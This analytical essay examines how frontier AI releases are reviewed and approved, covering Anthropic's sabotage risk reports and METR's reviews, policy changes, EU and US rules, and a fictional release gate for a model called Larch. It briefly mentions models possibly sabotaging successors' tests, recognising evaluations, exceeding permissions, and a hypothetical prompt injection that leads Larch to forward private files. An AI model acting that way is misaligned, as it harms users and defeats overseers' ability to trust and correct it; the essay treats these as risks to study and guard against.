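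Anthropic's first reason for doubting that the models have severe hidden misalignment is its experience with earlier Claude models, which resembles the assumption about the Nimrod. Anthropic gives three other reasons, so it isn't simply assuming that Claude is "safe anyway". But a new model can differ from the last one far more than an old aircraft changes from year to year, so a good record is less reassuring for a model than for an aircraft.

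### The pilot report of 2025

Anthropic (2025) first tried the method on Claude Opus 4, in a pilot report on the risk of sabotage. An AI company's own staff use its models heavily, so a misaligned model might, for example, tamper with the tests of its successor. Anthropic claimed that this kind of risk was "very low but not negligible". METR (2025) quotes Anthropic as saying that the models did not "pose a significant risk of autonomous actions that contribute significantly to later catastrophic ..."

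Anthropic asked for two reviews. One came from its Alignment Stress-Testing team, a group of employees assigned to find weaknesses in the company's safety work. The other came from METR, which received a good deal that the public did not:

- the report without redactions
- an unredacted draft of the internal team's review
- written answers to its questions
- interviews with key employees.

METR had far better access than readers of a system card get, though reading the internal critique may have steered it towards the same concerns. It also had to accept many answers without verifying them, and warned that its methods would not hold up if a developer tried to game the review.

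METR agreed that the risk was low but disputed some of the reasoning. PulseAugur's *METR finds Anthropic's Claude Opus sabotage risk low but urges deeper analysis*, an automated summary of this review and a later one, highlights two disagreements. The models might recognise tests, which would weaken the evidence of their good behaviour, and they might misbehave in ways nobody had noticed. The first problem could undermine several claims at once.

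The internal team raised its own concerns. Anthropic largely agreed with both reviews, but noted that it did not endorse every concern and that more discussion might have settled some of the differences. It listed possible improvements in an appendix and published the disagreements unresolved. That seems better than negotiating until the reviewers dropped their objections.

The reviews could not have affected the release, because Anthropic launched Opus 4 in May 2025 and did not finish the report until 26 October. Anthropic had already decided that the model fell below the threshold at which its policy would require such a report, so no decision depended on its conclusion. The pilot was practice on an easy case. In *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk*, a commentator welcomed it as the first thing like a safety case from an AI developer but found its conclusion unsurprising.

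### Harder cases in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic determined that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the threshold for automating AI research. But Anthropic (2026) admitted that ruling this out had become difficult and required judgements "more subjective than we would like." It therefore published a sabotage report, as it had promised to do for any model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. Anthropic did not wait for proof that the model had crossed the threshold, and neither did OpenAI with Astra later that year.

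METR received five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version, along with the draft internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR (2026) reviewed two versions of the report, dated 11 February and 3 March, and expected Anthropic to update the public text to match the second. The report's argument was evidently still changing weeks after the public started using the model.

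Anthropic's August 2026 report covered several models, including an unreleased one. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, goes through the lapses Anthropic discusses, including a case of unmonitored AI agents with access to sensitive resources. Anthropic would have left that case out if it cared only about supporting evidence. It also included Claude's review of the misalignment chapter, which isn't independent when the question is whether Claude is trustworthy.

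The main dispute was about a threshold for AI speeding up AI research. Under Anthropic's policy, one way to cross it is for the company to "observe or expect" twice the normal rate of progress (two years' progress in one), plausibly because AI is doing much of the research. If the effective computing power behind a model normally grows 9-fold each year, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) at the doubled rate.

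On 8 July, Anthropic clarified that steady progress would not count towards the threshold, even if only AI tools kept it from slowing down. Its reason is plausible, since the threshold is meant to detect runaway acceleration. But Anthropic revised the criterion a week before 15 July, the date of the models that METR judged against it.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed little catastrophic risk but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Readers therefore can't easily check who was right, though METR could still publish its main conclusions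 and describe what was missing.

Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and its investor filings soon moved closer to METR's view. According to Ghosts in the Machine's *Anthropic* (2026), the company told investors on 2 November that it might "imminently" meet the threshold and that it had once noticed such an acceleration only afterwards. METR's review came out on the 5th. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic announced on the 10th that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. In the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, published a day earlier, Anthropic had placed that model below the threshold, with some uncertainty.

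METR may have influenced this change. Anthropic had checked METR's text for secrets, so it probably knew the verdict before publication. But a company also has legal reasons to warn investors about risks, and fast progress appeals to people buying its shares. Outsiders know of no release that changed because of METR's reviews.

| Report | METR's review published | Models already in use? | Visible result |
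|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 pilot | October 2025 | Yes, publicly since May | A list of possible improvements |
| Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | Yes, publicly since February | A revised report |
| August 2026 report | November 2026 | Yes, by mid-July | A public dispute about the threshold |

METR gained some independence over the year. In the spring it assessed several companies for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (METR, 2026). Some companies had the right to approve the text in earlier arrangements, but none had it for this report. METR still warned that the project "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

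### Who decides

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets the rules for these reports, and it was still the current version when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December. Anthropic publishes a report every three to six months. A decision goes through these steps:

1. Anthropic's own specialists assess the risks and write the draft.
2. Other staff look for gaps and weak methods, and usually some trusted outsiders do too.
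3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release should go ahead.
4. They send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps to oversee the company.
5. If the report is to have a full outside review, the reviewers receive it within a week of the board and have 30 days to comment.

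The outside review therefore comes after the decision. Anthropic intends to "work toward" finishing it before the board and the trust look at the report, but it would still come after the two executives' decision. In Norway, outside consultants report before Parliament votes, so their findings can affect the vote.

The policy requires outside review only if a report covers a model that Anthropic believes has crossed the AI research threshold and the public version leaves out so much that readers cannot judge the conclusions. Anthropic or its overseers decide whether each condition is met. METR's dispute shows why this is a problem. If the July models had crossed the threshold, a heavily redacted report on them would have needed outside review, but METR's opinion could not trigger the requirement. The trust can also ask for a review at any time, which is a useful safeguard if its members are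 willing to use it.

The November announcement does not clearly change this either. Anthropic has met the threshold based on models it expects to build, but the requirement depends on the models that a report covers. Under the current wording, the company could meet the threshold even if none of its models does.

The rules for choosing reviewers are stricter. A reviewing organisation must have no financial interest in Anthropic, the people doing the work must have no close personal ties there, and the trust must approve the choice. Reviewers may publish their criticisms, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them, as long as they leave out confidential details.

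Anthropic also has to show the unredacted report to at least 200 employees, who can report violations of the policy anonymously. Many of them will know whether the report describes the company's practices accurately, which an outside reviewer may have to take on trust. But they work for the company they would be criticising, and often own shares in it.

If a new model arrives between reports and is significantly more capable than its predecessors, Anthropic has to publish an analysis of the model's risks, but the policy does not require an outside review of that analysis.

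### The promise to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic had a simpler rule that did not depend on what other developers did. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) contained a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February, separated what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry recommendations are more demanding, and Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally." It still promises to delay models that cross the research threshold in two cases. If Anthropic clearly leads, it will delay until it has a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it loses the lead. If it has strong evidence that all its closest rivals can make such an argument, it will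 delay until its own safeguards match theirs.

Neither promise applies in a close race between developers who can't verify one another's safeguards, which is when the pressure to release is greatest. The change also leaves fewer binding criteria for judging whether a release is premature.

Anthropic's reason is that one company's pause might not make the world safer. If a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the developer that stopped can no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for. The argument may well be right, but it is also the most convenient one for someone who wants to release a model. The policy's one good check on this argument is that both the board and the trust must approve the report if a decision to proceed depends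 heavily on comparison with rivals' risks. At OpenAI, a sponsor could make a similar comparison without any public announcement.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, took much of the responsibility for it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if others made no similar commitments. He also thought some of the old requirements had distorted the company's safety work. He conceded that people had easily got the impression that the policy was a binding promise, and that Anthropic was responsible for this. One reader replied under the post that Anthropic employees had told him to treat the policy as a binding promise and hold the company to it. Mowshowitz objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people had relied on the promise when making important decisions.

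Other critics worried more about the effect on the industry. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* described a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up development, and faster development gives everyone a reason to loosen them further. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research group GovAI, shared some of this worry, since rivals could use the change as an excuse. GovAI still preferred honesty about the company's limits to a promise it would not keep, and thought the new risk reports valuable, though they still rely largely on Anthropic's self-reporting. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute was harsher, describing the company in *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* as dropping a "veneer of safety" and arguing that it had always paid too little attention to ordinary harms from existing chatbots.

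Anthropic's old policy was weaker than a law because the company could revoke it, but it still had some value. To release a model without adequate safeguards, Anthropic would have had to break its promise publicly, and the embarrassment would have helped anyone inside the company who wanted to wait. Now that person has to persuade executives on the merits, and those executives can see what rivals are doing.

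The dispute resumed in November, the day before Anthropic's shares started trading. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses the company of racing to build AI that improves itself while warning that such AI could escape human control, of quietly weakening its safety pledges, and of using its reputation to court investors. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company." Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*, reports that the Center for AI Safety organised the statement and that its announcement cites the February change. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, counted more than 1,000 signatories within a week and put the share sale at over $81 billion, the largest ever.

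The charge about weaker pledges is well founded, and anyone can check it by comparing the two versions of the policy. "Quietly" is less fair, because Anthropic published the new text along with its reasons. Unlike METR's reviews, the statement is a verdict on the company as a whole, and it doesn't name a model that Anthropic should have held back or a false claim in a risk report. The signatories include people who want AI development to stop, people who want it to go faster and founders of other AI companies, and they probably signed for different reasons. The share sale is still a good reason to read Anthropic's reports sceptically, because a company worth $1.5 trillion has a lot to gain from looking safe.

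### The delay of November 2026

Twelve days after the statement, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, postponed the public release of a model and limited employees' use of it, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) also describes a pause in general releases. Amodei attributed the delay to the company's misuse classifiers, which detect and block dangerous requests and which Anthropic had found were not yet good enough for more capable models. He left open a further delay if progress was unsatisfactory by January.

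By that account, Anthropic's own testing caused the delay by revealing a specific fault in one safeguard. OpenAI had similarly measured dishonesty in GPT-6.1 before cancelling it. Amodei did not attribute the decision to METR or to a risk report. Outside reviewers may have contributed, since some were already working inside the company, but nobody has shown that they did.

Anthropic may have had other motives. Amodei announced the delay in an essay calling for laws to slow AI development, and it gave him a useful example of restraint. Anthropic had also released its flagship only three weeks earlier, so it probably lost less than usual by waiting. Six weeks without a new model was still a real sacrifice. The limits on employees' use are even stronger evidence of sincerity, because they slowed the company's own work and customers would never have noticed if it had skipped them.

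Anthropic has started to address the problems of timing and access. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a commitment to give evaluators "employee-like access". CyberScoop names METR, SecureBio and Accenture among them. An evaluator who works beside the staff can see a test result the week it comes in and object while the release is still undecided. The company will also try waiting two weeks before it uses a new frontier model to help train later ones, which would leave time for objections.

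The evaluators still have no veto. Under the current policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can read a damning review, disagree with it and proceed. Even without giving outsiders a veto, Anthropic could require the two executives to wait for the review of a new flagship model and answer it in writing before they decide. The policy allows reviewers 30 days, which would have fitted within the six-week delay.

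## Legal requirements and proposals for release approval

Anthropic's executives may overrule their reviewers because no law prevents it. In early December 2026, neither the European Union nor the United States required a developer to get permission before releasing a frontier model. Some laws require developers to assess a model's risks and explain their decisions, and members of Congress have proposed stricter requirements.

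### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act covers any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning harm on a very large scale. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but developers that don't sign must comply in another way.

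METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based mainly on the Code, shows how a signatory's process might work:

1. The developer starts to identify risks when the main training run begins. It always considers cyberattacks, weapons such as biological ones, loss of control over the model, and large-scale manipulation of people.
2. It defines levels of risk and the safeguards that each level requires, including at least one level that its models have not yet reached.
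3. It tests the model and decides whether each risk, and the total, is acceptable. If not, it adds safeguards and assesses the model again.
4. It reports the results and its reasoning to the EU's AI Office.

Signatories must make this judgement before proceeding with development and before release, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The developer decides what counts as acceptable, but must explain in its report why the risks are acceptable, what foreseeable conditions would undermine that conclusion, and how it reached its decision, including whether outsiders influenced it. OpenAI (2026) includes its rule about writing down why the remaining risk is acceptable in a document explaining how its practices fit the Code and California's law.

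The Code also calls for independent outside evaluators, and under the Code at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. That is long by industry standards. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen compared recent models and found that GPT-5 apparently had the longest documented period of outside access. METR received it exactly four weeks before its release.

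Developers must repeat the full assessment when a model changes materially. They must also update the report on their most capable models at least every six months, which could catch a gradual decline that no single model update would reveal. But a developer can skip the outside evaluators and the six-monthly update if it considers the model "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed, so the sponsor's own description of a model can still determine how much scrutiny it gets.

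The AI Office receives the report but does not approve the release. Since August 2026, the Act has let the Commission fine developers and require them to restrict or withdraw a model. These powers would have little effect on weights that people had already downloaded.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main requirements apply to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. Each company must publish a framework that explains how it assesses catastrophic risks, uses outside evaluators and reviews its safeguards when it decides to release a model or use it extensively internally. It must also publish a summary of its risk assessment with each new model.

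California's SB 53 does not give anyone the power to stop a release. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation from a large frontier developer, which is less than 0.2% of such a company's yearly revenue.

A developer that skips a test its own framework requires has released the model prematurely and may also have broken the law. But a company can change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, so it could relax a criterion just before a launch and justify the change afterwards.

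### The White House accord and federal review

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. A company sets up controls to monitor its models, an internal team checks that the controls work, an outside auditor checks them too, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports.

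The accord had no deadlines until 3 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what the companies then agreed to do:

- **By 31 December 2026:** form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a plan for technical safety controls.
- **By 31 January 2027:** have minimum internal standards for those controls in place.

The companies also "will aim" to have the board committee meet by the January date, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The auditors have no deadline to finish, and the published commitments don't require any release to wait for them.

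The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." An auditor might find serious faults in a company's controls, but the company chooses the auditor, and judging whether controls work is different from judging whether a particular model is ready for release.

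The federal government also reviews some models before release, which developers submit voluntarily to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the Commerce Department. An executive order of 2 June led to a framework for these reviews, but the administration did not publish it at first. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and its allies were still asking for it on 9 September in their *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). Without the framework, outsiders couldn't tell what a model had to pass or what would happen if it failed.

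Without a mandatory review system in place, the government issued an export control directive on 12 June that in effect suspended access to Anthropic's Fable 5 worldwide. Sexton (2026) writes in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, that another company had found a way around the model's safeguards and alerted officials who had played no part in earlier safety evaluations. The administration later lifted the restrictions without explaining its decision or what had made the model safe. Sexton concludes that the government already has a veto over releases but no published standard for using it.

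### Three bills in Congress

On 4 December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared the three main bills on frontier AI, none of which had become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stricter state laws in place.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Introduced in July, since revised | Introduced by Senator Adam Schiff | Discussion draft |
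| Who reviews | New regulator; licensed private auditors in the July version | New regulator | New regulator, with government evaluators inside AI companies |
| When | Evaluations, with no required decision before release in the July version | Before release | Continuing presence inside the company |
| Who can block | The government; in the July version, the Commerce Secretary by emergency order | The government, by refusing approval | The government, which could also limit how fast capabilities grow |

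The MONITOR Act comes closest to a stage gate, because an advanced model could not be released until the government had approved it. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.

The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards. Under the July version, a private auditor that found an imminent catastrophic risk had 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary, who could then suspend the model, even during development. If no one reported such a risk, the release went ahead, because, as Sexton points out, that version did not require anyone to decide before launch whether to block a model.

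The SAFE AI draft would put evaluators where they could see problems early, and would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. But most of its measures would not start for 18 months. OpenAI released GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 less than three months apart, so several generations of models could appear before the evaluators arrived.

Anthropic has taken different positions on the government's power to block AI releases. In June, two days before the government suspended Fable 5, Anthropic asked Congress to require independent tests and let the government block or delay dangerous releases (Quartz, 2026). In October, *Politico* published a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make dangerous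 releases legally harder to prevent than they are now.

### A fixed testing period before internal use

If approval is required only before public release, the developer can still use the model internally while waiting for it. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* warns against delaying a model's release without also delaying its development and internal use. During such a delay, staff could use the model to build its successor while people outside the company had no chance to find its faults.

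On 11 November, annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposed a legal minimum wait before a company could use a new model internally. The wait would start at 10 days and might eventually rise to 90. It would work like this:

1. The developer saves versions of the model, called checkpoints, throughout training.
2. It computes a hash of each checkpoint it may want to use and files the hash with an auditor. A hash is a short fingerprint of the exact weights, so the auditor can identify the version without holding a copy.
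3. For the set number of days, staff may test that checkpoint for safety or train it further, but may not use it for other work.
4. When the time is up, they may use that checkpoint. If the auditor later hashes the model in use and gets a different result, it is not the version the company registered.

The rule would apply once any version of a new model was substantially more capable than the last model to complete a waiting period. In an emergency, the auditor could let the developer use one named checkpoint early, for example to counter a model that was already causing damage.

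A fixed wait should weaken deadline pressure because cutting tests would no longer bring the first day of use forward. If the law applied to every developer, none would fall behind a domestic rival by using the whole period. Unlike the FDA's deadlines, which set a latest date for a decision, this rule would set an earliest date. Pressure could still return at the end of the wait because the core rule sets no passing score. A team that found a serious fault on the ninth day of ten would have much the same reasons to go ahead as before.

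Repairs are also a problem because fixing a fault changes the weights and therefore the hash. If every repair restarts the clock, the team has a reason to explain faults away, but if repairs don't restart it, the developer could register an early version and then deploy a very different one. A rule could allow small repairs, but somebody would have to define "small" and check the result.

The auditor would also need enough access to find versions that the company never registered, and a way to tell safety testing from ordinary research labelled as safety testing. It is also unclear how long the wait should be. Because some faults appear only when many copies of a model work together or when one works on a task for a long time, annawang suggests lengthening the wait as models improve.

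Amodei has proposed a similar wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer uses a new model for AI research. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tests this idea in a forecasting model of AI progress. In the forecast, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by about four months, and Anthropic's 14-day version delayed it by about one. The effect was small because researchers could keep working with the previous AI model, which was only slightly worse. This is disappointing for anyone who hoped for the extra year or two that Amodei wanted. But it is good news for a release gate if the forecast is right, because the wait would give testers time while slowing research fairly little.

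### Is a bias check required anywhere?

The rules now in force require developers to assess models and explain their decisions. None clearly requires a bias check on the developer's case for release, although Norway and Britain require such checks for public projects.

The EU Code comes closest to a bias check in its passage on a "healthy risk culture", which suggests that companies give the staff who assess risks enough independence and the right incentives to encourage an unbiased assessment. This might well make reports more honest, but it doesn't assign anyone to challenge the argument for a particular release.

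SB 53 addresses deliberate slanting more directly by forbidding materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Strategic misrepresentation could therefore be illegal, but the law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, which would generally protect honest optimism. Penalties also come after the statement, so the ban doesn't give decision-makers a corrected estimate before they decide.

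The White House accord calls for auditors to check controls. Hashim and colleagues' comparison of the three bills focuses on evaluating models and blocking dangerous ones. A new regulator could presumably require an independent challenge to the developer's case as part of its evaluations, but that would depend on the final law and the regulator.

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) makes a detailed proposal for such a challenge. Companies would record every consequential decision before acting on it, including who supplied the evidence, who challenged it and who decided. The challenger's pay and promotion could not depend on approval, and the record would show whether the company accepted, overrode or ignored the objection. An outside supervisor would know the challenger's name but the public would not, which would protect junior staff.

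Rosenbacke and colleagues also want companies to publish how many decisions changed after a challenge. Outsiders have almost no such figures for AI releases. A company could inflate the count with easy objections to minor decisions, so the supervisor would need to read the records as well as count them.

### Arguments over outside approval

Outside approval takes the final decision away from people who gain from the launch, and it can bind every developer in a country at once. Binding them all would largely address Anthropic's worry about falling behind domestic rivals if it paused alone, but not its worry about foreign ones. ARI (2026) and other groups argued in a letter to the Senate that AI companies cannot be trusted to set their own safety rules. They asked for binding standards, mandatory independent audits and more examination of models before internal and public use.

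The most obvious objection to mandatory review is delay. Sexton, who supports such review, concedes that developers release models every few months while agencies such as the FDA can take years to act. The EU Code's 20 business days suggest that outside testing could take far less time, but officials would also have to weigh the results and might face a court challenge. Congress could set them a deadline, but that might lead to rushed decisions, as critics suspect happens at the FDA.

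The Fable 5 directive makes the risk of political interference harder to dismiss. Sexton asks whether the administration, which was already in a dispute with Anthropic, would have treated OpenAI the same way. A licensing law could increase this risk by giving officials a say over every launch, or reduce it by requiring published criteria and written reasons, neither of which Anthropic's customers got in June.

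Release decisions could still have been political under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, despite its use of private auditors, because the Commerce Secretary would have decided whether to block a model. The developers would also have paid the auditors, who might have been lenient to keep the work.

Expertise may be the most immediate obstacle. CAISI has a budget of $15 million, and Sexton thinks it needs at least $100 million a year. A regulator that can't run its own tests would have to rely on the developer's results and account of them, so it would need a bias check at least as much as the developer's executives do.

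## A release gate with bias checks, worked through

A developer could set up a release gate with bias checks now, without waiting for a law to require one. The example below takes a fictional model called Larch through such a gate. Larch is a frontier model that can write code and operate a computer, and its developer, staff and figures are fictional too. The gate has six steps:

1. The company fixes the criteria before the final tests.
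2. The sponsor, who is the head of the product team, writes the case for release.
3. A reviewer estimates the risk without seeing the sponsor's figure.
4. The team holds a pre-mortem, and anyone who disagrees with the release says so in writing.
5. One named person decides.
6. Some months later, the company scores the forecasts.

### Criteria before results

The company finalizes Larch's criteria six weeks before the earliest possible launch. Ziosi and colleagues describe this as the standard order in risk management, where planners decide how much risk is acceptable before anyone measures it.

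| Criterion | Larch's result |
|---|---|
| Refuses at least 95% of 1,000 dangerous biology requests | 97% |
| Refuses at least 80% of them when testers use known tricks | 84% |
| Exceeds its permissions in at most 1% of 2,000 simulated office tasks | 0.9% |
| Completes none of ten realistic attacks on a company network | None completed |

Larch passes all four tests, though the one on permissions only narrowly. It exceeded its permissions in 18 of the 2,000 tasks (0.9%), and a model with a true rate of 1.4% could do that well by luck. Larch still passes because the company had agreed to judge by the measured rate. Tightening the criterion now would break the same rule that stops the sponsor from loosening it, but the reviewer can take the narrow margin into account when estimating the risk.

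The company borrowed two ideas from Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* (version 2, April 2026). Meta hides some of its safety tests from the teams that train its models, which makes it harder to train a model to pass them. It also counts an unfinished test against the model. For example, if a model solves at least 75% of any category of simple hacking challenges, with ten attempts at each, Meta provisionally rates it as high risk and does not deploy it until harder tests are complete. Larch's developer likewise treats a missing result as a failure.

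Because Larch meets the criteria, releasing it now would not be premature in the sense defined earlier, though it could still be a mistake.

### Which past releases are comparable?

The reviewer starts with a step from Meta's framework. For each frontier model, Meta outlines the expected abilities, planned form of release, intended uses and computing power needed. It compares the model on these points with its own and other companies' models to identify a "reference class" of similar ones. Meta uses this class to track whether the new model is performing as expected, and to anticipate its risks, the tests it will need and the safeguards that might suit it. It also tests the comparison models and publishes their results alongside the new model's.

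Flyvbjerg's reference class forecasting is based on how often comparable projects went wrong, whereas Meta mainly compares what the models can do and how they behave. Meta does consider reported incidents from other models when it assesses residual risk, but its framework doesn't require staff to calculate how often such incidents happen. Larch's reviewer adds that calculation.

The reviewer first defines "going wrong" as an emergency restriction within 90 days of public launch. The US government had Anthropic's Fable 5 suspended within days of its release, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). OpenAI at first limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners", also at the government's request, according to Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) in *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta*. Fable 5 would count under the reviewer's definition, but GPT-5.6 would not,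 because OpenAI limited access before the public launch. In a small sample, the choice of definition can noticeably change the answer.

The reviewer then finds 40 past releases and tries three reference classes. The last column shows the range of true rates consistent with each record at the 95% level.

| Reference class | Emergency restrictions | Rate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own releases | 0 of 12 | 0% | 0–26% |
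| All releases | 3 of 40 | 7.5% | 2–20% |
| The eight most similar to Larch | 2 of 8 | 25% | 3–65% |

Suppose that an emergency restriction would cost $200 million, and that another four weeks of testing and repair would cost $10 million and halve the chance of a restriction. Waiting is then worthwhile if the present chance is above 10%. At 7.5%, waiting saves an expected $7.5 million, which is less than the $10 million it costs, so the company should release Larch now. At 25%, it saves an expected $25 million, so the company should wait. The choice of class therefore determines the decision, even though all three ranges include 10% and none of the records can show whether the chance is above it.

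The eight similar releases are more relevant, but one more or one fewer restriction among them would change their rate by 12.5 percentage points, compared with 2.5 points in the full set. The difference between the two rates may also be a coincidence, since at least two of the three restricted releases would fall in a given group of eight by chance about one time in ten. The evidence would be weaker still if the reviewer had picked the eight after seeing which releases went wrong, so the company makes reviewers write down what "similar" means before they look up the outcomes.

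Larch's reviewer settles on 16%, roughly halfway between 7.5% and 25%, and records it as a judgement.

### A catastrophe that has not happened yet

None of these figures covers a catastrophe such as a model helping someone start a deadly epidemic. The 40 releases include no such event, but that is weak evidence that the risk is low. If every release had a 7% chance of causing a catastrophe, there would still be about a 1 in 20 chance of seeing none in 40 releases.

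Much smaller chances also matter when the loss is large enough. If a catastrophe would cost $100 billion, a chance of one in 10,000 is an expected loss of $10 million, as much as Larch's four-week delay would cost. The company would need about 30,000 releases without a catastrophe to be reasonably confident that the chance was below one in 10,000. Those releases would also have to be alike, but frontier models keep gaining new abilities. When OpenAI rated Astra Critical for hacking, for example, it had no earlier releases of its own at that level to count.

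Larch therefore judges catastrophic risk at its gate by directly testing what the model can do and how well the safeguards hold, rather than by past frequency. A failed test stops the release, however good the record of past models is.

### Two estimates and a pre-mortem

The sponsor's case for release describes Larch's benefits and estimates four numbers that determine whether a delay is worthwhile. The reviewer is a risk analyst whose pay does not depend on the launch. The analyst estimates the same numbers from the test results, the past releases and the company's accounts before reading the sponsor's case, because an estimate made after seeing the sponsor's "4%" would probably be closer to it.

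| | Sponsor | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an emergency restriction if Larch launches now | 4% | 16% |
| Chance after four more weeks | 3% | 8% |
| Loss from a restriction | $150 million | $200 million |
| Cost of the delay | $15 million | $10 million |
| Expected result of waiting | Loses $13.5 million | Gains $6 million |

Correcting only the risk would not change the decision. With the reviewer's two chances and the sponsor's two dollar figures, waiting would save $12 million and cost $15 million, so the company should still launch.

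The decision-maker therefore asks where all four numbers came from. The sponsor's 4% is based on the company's own 12 releases, none of which went wrong. The $150 million leaves out compensation to customers, and the $15 million includes sales that the company would still make a month later. The sponsor may honestly have overlooked these problems, and the reviewer can correct the figures without proving otherwise. The sponsor and reviewer can both revise their estimates after comparing them, but the originals stay in the record.

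Next, the team runs a pre-mortem, imagining that the company has had to restrict Larch a month after launch. Experiments suggest that pre-mortems uncover useful risks but may also reduce confidence in good plans, so a long list of fears is not a reason to stop Larch. One engineer suggests that Larch, while reading a customer's email, followed hidden instructions in a stranger's message and forwarded private files. None of the company's tests covers that. For each item on the list, someone has to point to an existing test, build a new one or explain why the risk is acceptable.

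One tester also objects that nearly all of the refusal tests were in English. The objection goes into the record in the tester's own words, so nobody can soften it in a summary. The decision-maker must accept or overrule it and give a reason.

### The decision

The chief risk officer makes the decision, and her name goes on it. She sends Larch back for four weeks, the outcome Cooper calls a recycle. The team must build a test for hidden instructions and repeat the refusal tests in five more languages. She sets the pass marks for both before the team runs them. Until Larch returns to the gate, staff may use it only for this work.

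She accepts the reviewer's argument that waiting is worth the money. But she says she would have released Larch if the pre-mortem and the tester had not identified specific work for the team, because waiting alone would not lower the risk.

### Who can overrule the reviewers

The sponsor cannot overrule Larch's chief risk officer. The chief executive can, but must give written reasons to a board committee, which has two working days to reverse the decision before launch.

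Executives at the main developers have more freedom. The comparison below draws mainly on the index from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. It covers what the companies had published by early June 2026.

| Developer | Who decides on a release | Who could reverse the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Unclear; the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve only if the case depends heavily on rivals' risks |
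| OpenAI | Company leadership, which can reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice | The board |
| Google DeepMind | An unnamed "appropriate governance function" | No one named |
| Meta | The Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk | Unclear; the board oversees compliance |
| xAI | No one named | No one named |

The index also covers Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai, but none had published its own safety framework. OpenAI's entry could change, because the company began rewriting its framework in August, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

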